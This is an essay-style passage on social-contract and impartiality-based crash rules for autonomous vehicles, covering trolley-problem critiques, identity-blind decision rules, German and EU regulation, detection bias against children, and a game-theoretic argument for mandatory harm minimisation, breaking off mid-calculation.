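# Social-contract rules for unavoidable crashes by autonomous vehicles

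## What is the problem, and why try to settle it by agreement?

An autonomous vehicle drives itself without a human ready to take over. It will sometimes face an unavoidable collision, in which every available manoeuvre puts at least one person at serious risk. A crash rule, fixed in advance, determines what the vehicle does then, such as braking in a straight line or swerving towards the side with fewer people. Philosophers began publishing on what the rule should be in 2014, a few years after legal scholars, as Nyholm recounts in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018). Some philosophers draw on the social contract tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a rule is justified if the people who live under it would agree to it. For crashes, the proposal is that the vehicle should follow a rule that all road users, including passengers and pedestrians, would agree to,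 and that the rule should be identity-blind, meaning that it ignores personal characteristics such as age, sex, health and social status.

Driverless taxis are now common enough to give the question some practical importance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reached 14 US cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September and reported 201 collisions for the quarter, a count that includes any contact, however minor, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had a presence in 30 cities by October, some of them still at the testing stage, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*).

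### A crash rule that nobody writes

An autonomous car has a crash rule even if nobody wrote one, because its design determines what it does when it cannot avoid hitting someone. If the software's only instruction for emergencies is to brake, then the crash rule is to brake and hit whatever is ahead. If the driving system is a neural network that learned from examples, there may be no code that mentions victims, but the training data and the penalties that engineers attached to different errors still make the car more likely to turn one way than another. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan makes the related point in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) that small design choices can shift risk between passengers and pedestrians, and that the balance can change again as the system learns, in ways the programmers did not intend.

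Handing control back to a person does not solve the problem, because human reactions are often too slow and a robotaxi may have no one in it. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for nearly half the miles they drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. Simply braking is the best response to many emergencies, but Nyholm points out that a slippery road or heavy traffic close behind can rule that out. He compares planning only for the easy cases to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was "unsinkable".

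Engineers also make this decision long before any crash. A human driver who swerves into a cyclist has had perhaps half a second to think, and other people make allowances for panic, but engineers have months. Their decision is more like passing a law than steering a car, because they make it with no particular victim in view and it applies to every vehicle that runs the software, in situations they never see.

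### The trolley problem and its limits

Most people meet this subject through the trolley problem. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into its path. Many people would pull the switch but refuse to push, although the numbers are the same. Strictly, the trolley problem is the puzzle of what could justify this difference. In a car version, the vehicle can either carry on and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes how newspapers took up the comparison around 2015 and kept returning to it for years.

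The trolley comparison is loose because a bystander at the switch knows what will happen on each track, while a vehicle has only estimates. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes the vehicle as acting on incomplete knowledge of its surroundings and working from probabilities, such as how likely the shape ahead is to be a person, how likely that person is to step out, and how likely they are to survive being hit. So a crash rule distributes risks, and who dies depends partly on luck. In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Geoff Keeling describes the problem this way. Imposing a risk of harm on at least one person is unavoidable, and somebody has to choose how to allocate the risks between people.

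The bystander in the trolley problem makes a single decision about the people on two particular tracks, whereas a crash rule is a standing policy for a whole fleet. Its designers adopt it before anyone knows who will be in the road, so they can sensibly ask only how vehicles should treat cyclists in a certain sort of position whenever the case comes up, not whether a particular cyclist should live.

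The people at risk in a trolley case also have no say, whereas real road users can vote, sue, complain to a regulator or refuse to get into the car. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich concludes that trolley cases pose the wrong kind of question, since they ask for one individual's choice where a society has to choose together. Trolley cases also leave out responsibility, which is one of the first things people ask about after a real crash. Nyholm notes that when students ask whether the person who pushes someone in front of the trolley would go to jail, philosophy teachers usually tell them to set the question aside.

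Some critics go further and doubt that vehicles will meet such dilemmas at all. Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice will rarely face a dilemma, while one moving fast enough to face a dilemma will have too little control to choose. Rebecca Davnall argues that if the car is otherwise working normally, braking hard is always safer than swerving. The early crashes that drew attention did not involve a machine choosing between victims either. A Google test car hit a bus in 2016. That year a Tesla on its Autopilot driver-assistance system also ran into a white truck that its sensors had missed, and in 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. These crashes are evidence that better perception and prediction will save more lives than any crash rule, which hardly anyone disputes, but a rule is still needed for any dilemmas that remain.

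Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, offers the fullest defence of the comparison, and it does not depend on trolley cases ever happening. Keeling likens trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles have no size and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law helps physicists understand real gases because it isolates how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Keeling argues that trolley cases similarly simplify a situation enough to show which features affect what is morally permissible.

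Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the autonomous vehicle brakes, the motorcycle will hit the crowd and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him or her but deflect the motorcycle away from the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks braking is surely permitted, and infers that something else matters too, probably the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Readers who don't share this intuition won't accept the inference, but the example gives them a specific judgment to argue about.

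Uncertainty, the most serious of the differences, gets a more technical reply. Decision theorists usually model a risky choice with a list of possible worlds, ω₁ to ωₙ, such as one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which she does not. Each action *a* has an outcome in each world. The vehicle has a degree of belief *cr* in each world and a measure *u* of how good or bad each outcome is, and on the best-known rule it picks the action with the highest expected value:

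Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) × u(outcome of *a* in ωᵢ)

Keeling says that trolley cases are about *u*, the value of each outcome. They help us decide what makes an outcome better or worse, which we need to know whether or not the vehicle is certain what situation it is in.

This seems right, with two limits. First, as Keeling notes, trolley cases are unsuitable as inputs to a program, because a real vehicle will not know precisely enough how many people are involved or what their chances are. They are useful for working out what matters, which designers can then take into account. The second limit concerns theories of agreement in particular. Such theories can require a rule to justify either the risks people face before the event (ex ante) or the harms they suffer after it (ex post). Once the vehicle knows exactly who will die under each option, the risk each person faces at that moment is the same as the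 harm that follows. A case whose outcomes are known for certain therefore cannot show which of the two a rule has to justify, and people who agree about everything else may disagree about this.

### Why agreement, and which kind?

One difficulty with programming cars to follow the correct moral principle is that people disagree about what it is. Himmelreich's central argument is that any rule based on a contested principle is unlikely to win broad acceptance, and that without broad acceptance it fails. The Moral Machine, an online survey that put crash dilemmas to millions of people, found that respondents' answers differed between countries on questions such as whether to spare the young before the old. The researchers also argued that a solution that satisfied every ethicist would be useless if citizens rejected it and stayed with ordinary cars.

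Keeling agrees that a crash rule needs public acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because the public could collectively endorse an immoral rule. People also readily accept laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on moral arguments. The objection counts against choosing a crash rule by opinion poll. It has less force against the hypothetical agreement most contract theorists have in mind, which is what people *would* accept under conditions that stop anyone from exploiting an advantage.

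Agreement is also attractive because a crash rule binds people who never chose the car, such as pedestrians, as well as the person who bought it. If manufacturers give too much weight to the safety of the passengers who pay them, Rahwan describes the added risk to pedestrians as a negative externality, meaning a harm to people outside the sale. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first, but he retracted the statement after an outcry. The episode fits the survey finding that people praise cars that minimise total harm but do not want to buy them.

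Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues have proposed that each user set the car's priorities with an "ethical knob". This would respect disagreement among users, but people outside the car would have no say in the settings. Patrick Lin, who calls adjustable settings a terrible idea, worries that some owners would choose on racist grounds. Nyholm considers a compromise in which owners choose within limits, perhaps to be more altruistic than the standard requires, but someone would still have to set those limits for everyone.

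Public authorities already make bargains of this sort. Rahwan gives the example of speed limits. Setting the limit to zero and banning cars would end road deaths, but it would also end driving, so regulators look for a balance that society is comfortable with. Rahwan calls the equivalent for machines an "algorithmic social contract". It would have to specify, among other things, how passengers and pedestrians share the safety gains from driverless cars.

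What people "would agree to" can mean different things, though. The oldest reading treats the agreement as a bargain. Contractarianism, in this sense, is the view that rules are justified if self-interested people would agree to them for their own benefit. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people have reason to accept a government because it lets strangers cooperate, and David Gauthier is among the modern philosophers who follow this approach. The standard illustration is the Prisoners' Dilemma. In the version given in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017), two prisoners each get two years if both stay silent and five if both inform; if only one informs, that one goes free and the other gets ten. Each is better off informing whatever the other does, so both inform and serve five years instead of two. Self-interest alone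 therefore gives both a reason to make a binding agreement to stay silent.

A bargain of this kind reflects what the bargainers already have. Someone who always travels in a large car will hold out for terms that suit large cars. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tried to remove that bias with the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. They might turn out to be the passenger or the child in the road. Rawls thought that people in this position would protect whoever ends up worst off, a rule called maximin, and the philosopher Derek Leben has applied it to crashes. Rawls's veil is thick and hides nearly everything people know about themselves, but a thinner one could hide only their place in some future accident. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) examines an argument that self-interested people behind this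 thin veil would choose to minimise harm, so the bargain and the veil can overlap.

T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks whether a rule can be justified to each person as a moral equal, rather than starting from self-interest. A rule fails if anyone could reasonably reject it. This approach is usually called contractualism, but usage varies. Philosophical Disquisitions files Rawls under "liberal contractarianism", while Nyholm uses "contractualist" for arguments from self-interest as well. The important difference is that a pedestrian's complaint carries weight in a bargain if the pedestrian can withhold something the others want, whereas Scanlon judges the complaint on its merits.

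On a fourth reading, the agreement is one people have already made. Rahwan observes that parts of any social contract are implicit in the norms of everyday life. In traffic, these include keeping to one's lane and giving way at a crossing. If road users have long accepted such rules, perhaps a vehicle should follow them in an emergency too. This approach avoids having to guess what imaginary people would choose. But people put up with many rules they were never in a position to refuse, and nobody made the existing traffic rules with driverless fleets in mind.

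Nyholm objects to any argument that first sets moral values aside and then asks what self-interest would choose. After a crash, people will want to know what value or principle directly justified what the car did. "It was in everyone's interest beforehand" may not satisfy the family of the person the car hit. This is a difficulty for the bargain, and also for the veil if the parties behind it are only looking after themselves. It is not a difficulty for Scanlon's version, which aims to justify the car's action to the person it hit.

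### Three cases

Three cases are enough to show where the candidate rules agree and where they differ. The figures in the table are all chances of survival, and nobody left out of it is at serious risk.

| Case | If the vehicle brakes and keeps its course | If the vehicle swerves |
|---|---|---|
| WALL | Four pedestrians: 0.05 each. Passenger: 0.99 | Four pedestrians: 0.99 each. Passenger: 0.01 |
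| PAVEMENT | Two cyclists ahead: 0.2 each. Bystander: unharmed | Two cyclists: unharmed. Bystander on the pavement: 0.3 |
| EQUAL | Person ahead: 0.3. Person in the next lane: unharmed | Person ahead: unharmed. Person in the next lane: 0.3 |

The WALL case comes from the account of Leben's work in Philosophical Disquisitions, which chose the numbers for illustration. Four pedestrians stumble out from behind a parked car, too close for an autonomous vehicle to stop, and the vehicle can avoid them only by steering into a solid wall. Its one passenger is slightly less likely to survive hitting the wall than any one pedestrian is to survive being hit by the vehicle.

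The other two cases are invented. In PAVEMENT, the cyclists are already in the vehicle's path, while the bystander is in no danger unless the vehicle turns. In EQUAL, one person is at risk whichever way the vehicle goes, and the odds are the same. The two people differ only in position, since one is in the vehicle's lane and the other is beside that lane.

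## What does a rule leave out when it ignores who the victims are?

Suppose that in EQUAL, where the odds are the same whichever way the vehicle goes, the person ahead is a woman of 70 and the person in the next lane is a man of 30. An identity-blind rule must produce the same manoeuvre if the two change places. This requirement excludes a policy of sparing the young or of sparing women, but it does not determine whether the vehicle should brake or swerve, since always braking and always swerving both satisfy it.

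### Impartiality as a negative relation

The philosopher Bernard Gert's 1995 account of impartiality helps explain why the requirement leaves so much open. For Gert, impartiality is purely negative, in that a choice is impartial when a certain sort of consideration doesn't influence it. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts by weight is impartial between the candidates in this sense, though the marks are worthless. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) applies this idea to crashes, where impartiality requires only that the victims' personal characteristics not influence who dies.

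A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *f* be the crash rule, which takes a description of the situation and returns a manoeuvre (or, if the rule uses chance, a probability for each manoeuvre). Split the description into the personal characteristics of the people involved, *p*, and everything else, *e*. The rule is identity-blind if, for any two sets of characteristics *p* and *p′*,

f(p, e) = f(p′, e)

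Under this condition, changing who the people are (*p*) while holding everything else (*e*) fixed never changes what the vehicle does. The condition doesn't settle which facts belong in *p* or how the vehicle should respond to those in *e*.

Paulo and colleagues put every difference between individuals into *p*. They also mention a looser notion of impartiality, which excludes only morally irrelevant differences. Someone who holds it could call a preference for doctors over criminals impartial because doctors do more for society. But people would then have to agree on which differences are morally relevant, and disagreement about such questions was a reason to look for an agreed rule. The strict notion avoids this dispute, but it has a drawback when people differ in physical vulnerability.

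### Which facts can a blind rule use?

A rule that ignores who the victims are usually leaves out their age, sex, health and social status. The other facts a vehicle might respond to are how many people are at risk, where they are, how easily they would be hurt and how they have behaved.

The number of people is the easiest factor to classify. A rule that saves the larger group is identity-blind because counting people doesn't require knowing who they are. Some lawyers and philosophers reject this rule because they think nobody may trade one life against several. They object to adding lives together, and their objection would apply just as much if all the people were exactly alike.

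A rule that ignores who people are can still consider where they are. The policy that a Mercedes representative announced in 2016, always to put the car's occupants first, is identity-blind because it protects whoever is in the car, young or old, rich or poor. Anyone who objects to it needs a further principle about how to share risk between people inside and outside the vehicle. If the rule ignored position as well, nothing would distinguish the two people in EQUAL, and the vehicle could treat them alike only by giving each the same chance, for instance with a virtual coin toss.

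Physical vulnerability is harder to classify because it can depend on how someone is travelling, which is part of their position, or on a personal characteristic such as age. A pedestrian is more vulnerable than a passenger, who is protected by a steel frame and an airbag, and an 80-year-old pedestrian is more vulnerable than a 25-year-old one.

In a hypothetical crash, a vehicle must hit one of two pedestrians, at the same speed either way. The younger would survive with probability 0.7 and the older with probability 0.4. A vehicle that used these figures to minimise expected deaths would hit the younger person, for 0.3 expected deaths instead of 0.6. It would value both lives equally, but it would not be identity-blind, because swapping the two people would change which way it steered. An identity-blind vehicle would have to use one survival probability for all pedestrians, such as the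 average of 0.55. The two options would then tie, and if the vehicle tossed a coin, the true expected number of deaths would be 0.45.

In this case, strict blindness to personal characteristics raises the expected number of deaths by 0.15. That is not a decisive objection, since the alternative is to steer at people because they are young and strong. But "minimise harm" and "ignore personal characteristics" can conflict. A harm-minimising rule stays blind only if its designers deliberately keep its injury estimates coarse.

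Cycle helmets raise a similar problem. A helmet is equipment, not part of a person's physical makeup, so a rule that ignores who the victims are could still take it into account. A vehicle that did so to minimise harm would tend to steer towards the cyclist who had taken the precaution of wearing one.

Conduct is the most disputed of these facts. Paulo and colleagues mention jaywalking as a case where people might reject impartiality, because some of those in danger may have caused the dilemma. They therefore treat a rule that responds to conduct as a departure from impartiality. On another view, such a rule can be impartial because it responds to what people do rather than who they are, and crossing against a red light may weaken a person's claim to protection. The notation allows either classification. If *e* includes conduct, a rule can disfavour people who cross on red and still ignore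 age and sex.

Few people would hold a four-year-old responsible for running into the road, but a vehicle could excuse the child only by estimating the child's age. A rule that responds to conduct must therefore either blame small children as if they were adults or consider a personal characteristic.

### From how not to decide to what to do

Earlier survey researchers described many people as wanting vehicles to treat potential victims "equally". Paulo and colleagues argue that this word conflates two ideas. It can mean that personal characteristics play no part in the choice, or that people get equal outcomes or an equal chance of a good outcome. For example, a vehicle might stay in its lane and kill a woman when it could have swerved and killed a man. If it would have stayed in its lane whoever was there, it has acted impartially, but it has not given the two people equal chances, since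 the woman dies simply because she was in the way.

As Paulo and colleagues put it, impartiality tells designers how *not* to decide. Designers have to add a compatible decision rule to get an instruction that a vehicle can follow. Paulo and colleagues discuss inaction (staying on course), random choice, alternation (taking the available manoeuvres in turn from one crash to the next) and saving as many lives as possible. They note that always swerving to the right would also qualify. In their experiment, the choice between such rules also affected the answers.

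In their most instructive case, an autonomous vehicle is about to hit a child and its mother. If it stays on course, it will kill both. If it swerves left, it will kill only the child, and if it swerves right, only the mother. The table compares this case with EQUAL and PAVEMENT. The figures are expected deaths, the sum of each person's probability of dying, and they are averages where a rule uses chance or takes turns.

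| Decision rule | EQUAL | PAVEMENT | Child and mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Hits the person ahead: 0.7 | Hits the cyclists: 1.6 | Kills both: 2 |
| Random choice | Hits either: 0.7 | Hits either side: 1.15 | Kills the child, the mother or both: 1.33 |
| Alternation | Each side in turn: 0.7 | Each side in turn: 1.15 | Each outcome in turn: 1.33 |
| Save the most | No answer | Hits the bystander: 0.7 | Swerves, but no direction given: 1 |
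| Save the most, then choose randomly | Hits either: 0.7 | Hits the bystander: 0.7 | Kills one of them: 1 |

Each of the first four rules has a problem in the case of the child and mother. Inaction kills a person whom the vehicle could have saved without making anyone else worse off. A random choice among all three manoeuvres does the same a third of the time. So does alternation, which also makes the outcome depend on what another vehicle did in an unrelated crash. Saving the most lives requires the vehicle to swerve but doesn't determine the direction, because one person dies on either side.

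Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules. The vehicle first discards every option that kills more people than necessary, which rules out staying on course, and then chooses randomly between left and right. Either the mother or the child dies, and neither age nor any other trait affects which. Before the vehicle chooses, each also has a lower chance of dying than under the other two rules. The child is certain to die under inaction, has a two in three chance of dying under a three-way lottery, and has a one in two chance under the combined rule. The mother's chances are the same. Neither has any reason to prefer the other two rules, which is the kind of result that social-contract theorists look for.

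The order in which a designer combines the rules matters. Saving the most people can end in a tie, which a second rule can then break. A rule of inaction always selects a single option, so any rule placed after it is never used. Anyone who wants to keep a presumption in favour of inaction has to add an exception, for instance that the vehicle may leave its course if doing so puts nobody new in danger. The child and the mother are both already in danger, so the exception applies and the vehicle swerves in a direction decided by a coin toss.

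Both combinations therefore handle the child and mother in the same way, but they differ in PAVEMENT. A vehicle that saves the most lives turns towards the bystander, while a vehicle with the modified presumption brakes because the bystander was not previously in danger, and probably kills the cyclists. Both are identity-blind, so a person must have some other reason to choose between them.

### What the law requires

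German lawmakers were the first to write a ban on considering personal characteristics into the rules for these crashes. They started from the report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the federal transport minister. Rule 9 of the report strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It then goes well beyond identity-blindness: "it is also prohibited to offset victims against one another". Yet general programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and the parties who generate the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

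These sentences are hard to reconcile, and the commission's members could not agree on a single explanation of them. To support the ban on offsetting, the report cites a Federal Constitutional Court judgment about hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. The report also accepts that a programme that lowers everyone's risk in advance could be in the interest even of the people it later harms. The members openly disagreed about situations where several people are already in immediate danger, but the report accepts that minimising the number of victims might be permissible in such cases. The child and mother are already in immediate danger, but the bystander in PAVEMENT is not, and the last clause of rule 9 seems to protect anyone in the bystander's position.

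The German act on autonomous driving, which came into force in July 2021, took over only part of this. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce damage and gives human life the highest priority. Where the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not give lives any further weighting based on personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). The explanatory memorandum gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples, and introduces them with *etwa* ("for instance"), so the list is open. It bases the provision on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. According to the memorandum, the bill goes no further because a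 statute could never list every dilemma, so a general framework for programming is more appropriate.

The act neither bans offsetting, as the commission did, nor tells manufacturers to save the larger group. How numbers affect the choice in PAVEMENT therefore depends on how one reads a general duty to reduce damage. A 2022 decree filled the gap about passengers by forbidding the system to put the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of the protection of those outside. This rules out the Mercedes policy, which the ban on personal characteristics could not do because the policy is identity-blind.

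The commission's report prohibited any *distinction* on personal grounds, while the act prohibits *weighting*, and this difference may also matter. A vehicle that used the 80-year-old's age only to predict the chance of death would be drawing a distinction. It may not be weighting, because it would count each expected death equally. It is probably safer to read the act as prohibiting this too, since age would still change the decision, but the text is ambiguous.

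In September 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission reported on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group declined to offer a concrete solution for every dilemma, partly because a vehicle that normally works by keeping risk low might have difficulty switching to a separate programme for dilemmas. The group also wanted the public to help settle such cases.

Binding EU rules followed two years later in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as carrying passengers within a predefined area. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the driving system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Like the German decree, the regulation forbids subordinating people outside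 the vehicle to those inside. It then adds a provision about vulnerability:

> "The vulnerability of road users involved should be taken into account"

The provision on vulnerability is easy to reconcile with the ban if vulnerability means exposure. Elsewhere the regulation uses "vulnerable road users" for pedestrians and cyclists, and a manufacturer can give them extra protection without considering their age or health. If vulnerability includes frailty, the two provisions conflict, and the ban has the stronger wording because it uses "shall" rather than "should". Wheelchair users are a difficult case on either reading. The regulation lists them among the road users a vehicle might have to detect, and a wheelchair is both a means of travel and a sign of someone's physical constitution.

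The EU amended these rules in March 2026 but left both provisions unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, and adapts several definitions, partly to keep pace with work at the United Nations. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted a general regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more general standard by calling for a statement of safety principles under which automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard does not by itself settle what a vehicle may take into account when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

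UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, comes closer to a complete crash rule. Hölzer (2025) explains in *Enter Technico* that it lets a vehicle swerve to avoid an imminent collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for everyone concerned. The manoeuvre must also not cause a collision with another road user in the vehicle's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. These conditions concern only risk and position, so they are identity-blind without mentioning identity. In both EQUAL and PAVEMENT, they would keep the vehicle from swerving into someone. By contrast, the German and EU bans on using personal characteristics give no instruction in EQUAL.

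### Blind in the text, unequal on the road

The legal bans concern distinctions that vehicles are not yet good at making. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate, reports that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status. Software can often guess someone's age from a clear photograph, but a vehicle in an emergency may have only a fraction of a second and a partial view of someone in a winter coat. Detection may well improve, which is a reason to have the bans in place beforehand.

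Hölzer adds that vehicles cannot always tell how many people are present, since one pedestrian may hide another. A rule that saves the larger group depends on that count. If a parent is walking in front of two children, the vehicle may detect only one person and steer towards all three. Inaction needs no count, so it is less prone to this error, which is partly why Hölzer favours braking as the default.

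A vehicle that cannot recognise groups can still treat them differently. Hölzer separates *preferential treatment*, where someone consciously decides to favour a group, from *unequal treatment*, which can arise without such a decision. Unequal treatment becomes discrimination when it is wrongful, for example because a manufacturer neglected a risk it could have foreseen. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) makes the related point that decision logic assigning values to lives can unintentionally become discriminatory.

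Hölzer traces unequal treatment to the sensors, the training data and the algorithms. Sensors have more difficulty with small objects, so they tend to detect children less well than adults. Engineers can reduce this effect but not remove it. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups for the system to learn to recognise them. How the algorithm treats different groups depends largely on what engineers optimise it for and how they test it. A good average detection rate can hide a poor one for people of a particular size or skin tone unless someone breaks the results down by group.

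Some arithmetic shows how much a small difference in detection can matter. Imagine a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, whose only crash rule is to brake at 8 m/s² as soon as it detects a person ahead. Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 13.9² / 16 ≈ 12.1 metres

If a vehicle detects an adult 12.1 metres away, it stops just in time. If it takes 0.2 seconds longer to detect a child in the same place, because the child is smaller, it travels another 2.8 metres before braking and hits the child at about 24 km/h. These figures are invented, but Hölzer describes the same mechanism. The child is worse off even though the rule does not mention age and nobody decided to favour adults.

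The vehicle's crash rule is identity-blind, because its instruction is the same for any person the vehicle has detected, but the vehicle as a whole is not, because replacing the adult with a child changes what it does. Gert's definition concerns influences on a choice, and one can say that the child's size influenced the detection and not the choice. That distinction is unlikely to matter much to the child's parents. A theory that has to justify the policy to the people it puts at risk should probably cover the whole vehicle, and therefore how detection failures divide the risk between groups.

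The bans in the German act and the EU regulation suit this problem less well because they concern how victims are weighted. The EU's new parking rules address it more directly. They require tests with the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest pedestrian, cyclist or similar person that the parking system can detect and respond to. The manufacturer specifies that size, so an approval authority can see the limit and test the car against it. In practice, however, a limit on size is also a limit on how young a child the car will stop for.

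Correcting the inequality requires the information that the crash rule has to ignore. Hölzer notes that to improve a system's detection of an under-represented group, engineers have to label that group in the training data. They also have to compare results between groups to find out whether the correction worked. This is consistent with a blind crash rule, provided the labels are used to improve detection and not to choose whom to hit. But a manufacturer who refused to collect data on age or skin tone, in the name of impartiality, would have no way of knowing whether its vehicles hit children or dark-skinned pedestrians more often.

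Since some differences will persist, Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Equal detection is not a sufficient standard, because a manufacturer could achieve it by making its vehicles slower to react to adults, which would help nobody. In the example above, driving more slowly where children are likely to be would do more good. At 40 km/h the same vehicle needs 7.7 metres to stop, and even with the extra 0.2 seconds it would stop about two metres short of the child.

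## Would self-interested road users agree to minimise total harm?

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that people who care only about their own survival would want the law to make every autonomous vehicle, including the one they ride in, minimise total harm. Each vehicle would choose the manoeuvre with the lowest expected total of deaths and injuries. This rule sounds utilitarian, and people who reject utilitarianism may refuse to live under it, so Gogoll and Müller try to justify it without a moral theory.

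### What happens if owners choose

*Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* proposes an "ethical knob" that would let the passenger choose the setting. Gogoll and Müller call this a personal ethics setting and think it would be self-defeating. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* sets out their reasoning for a simple world with two settings. One protects the car's occupants above all else, and the other minimises harm to everyone.

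*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their numerical example, which has three people in two cars. Suppose one person travels alone, two travel together, and each of the three is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars are about to collide, and the crash will kill everyone in one car and nobody in the other. If both cars minimise harm, the lone traveller always dies, so there is one death. If both protect their own occupants, each car is equally likely to be the one whose occupants die, so the average is 1.5 deaths.

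If we also assume that each car is equally likely to be the one whose manoeuvre determines the outcome, we can complete the payoff table. It shows the probability that Johanna, one of the three, will die.

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If Johanna's car protects her and the other car minimises harm, she survives whenever her own car settles the outcome. The other car settles it half the time and kills her only if she is the lone traveller, so her risk is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If her car minimises harm and the other car protects its occupants, she dies whenever the other car settles the outcome, which is half the time. She also dies if her own car settles it and she is the lone traveller, which adds 1/6 and brings her risk to 2/3.

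Johanna lowers her risk by 1/6 if she switches to protection, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such an option a dominant strategy. But if everyone switches, everyone's risk is 1/2 instead of 1/3, which makes this a Prisoners' Dilemma.

Gogoll and Müller expect many owners to be willing to sacrifice themselves for a larger group, but only if other owners would do the same. Once these people notice that selfish owners are taking advantage of them, they switch to selfish settings too. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan see the same temptation to free-ride in people's reluctance to buy harm-minimising cars, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Gogoll and Müller conclude that even selfish people would want the government to prescribe one mandatory setting. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous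 Vehicles* quotes the maxim they want this setting to follow: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The table covers only people in cars, however. Johanna gives up the protective setting in return for other owners giving up theirs, but a pedestrian has no setting to give up. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan give an example, which Bracanović also quotes, of two companies whose cars both prevent 80% of deaths. For every 100 deaths before automation, the first company's cars leave ten passengers and ten pedestrians dead, and the second's leave two passengers and eighteen pedestrians dead. Customers would flock to the second company. The total is 20 either way, so passengers gain exactly what pedestrians lose, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma everyone loses. People who are always passengers therefore have no selfish reason to want a law against the second company's cars.

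The argument also assumes a fixed number of autonomous vehicles. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) found that people in Britain and Japan were less willing to buy a driverless car with a mandated ethical setting than one that let them choose the setting. If a mandate kept enough people in more dangerous human-driven cars, it could leave everyone worse off than the selfish settings it replaced.

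### From ignorance to the average

A government could make any rule mandatory, so Gogoll and Müller need a separate argument for minimising harm. They observe that people don't know which position they will occupy in a future accident. They argue that a rational person should therefore assume they are equally likely to be in each position, and choose the rule that gives the best overall chance of escaping death and injury.

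The economist John Harsanyi had used this reasoning in 1953 to argue that a just society would distribute goods on utilitarian lines. In his equiprobability model, a community has N people, and whoever chooses the distribution has a 1/N chance of ending up in each person's place. If Uᵢ is the utility of position *i*, meaning how good that position is for whoever occupies it, the expected utility of a distribution is

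EU = Σᵢ (1/N × Uᵢ) = (Σᵢ Uᵢ) / N

The right-hand side is the community's average utility, so a selfish person who wants the highest expected utility will make the same choice as an average utilitarian. In a crash, the number of people is the same whichever way the vehicle turns, so the choice with the highest average utility also has the highest total.

The formula is easy to apply to WALL, in which a vehicle can brake and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall and probably kill its passenger. Count survival as 1 and death as 0, leaving injuries aside. There are five positions, each with a probability of 1/5:

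Brake: (4 × 0.05 + 0.99) / 5 = 0.238

Swerve: (4 × 0.99 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.794

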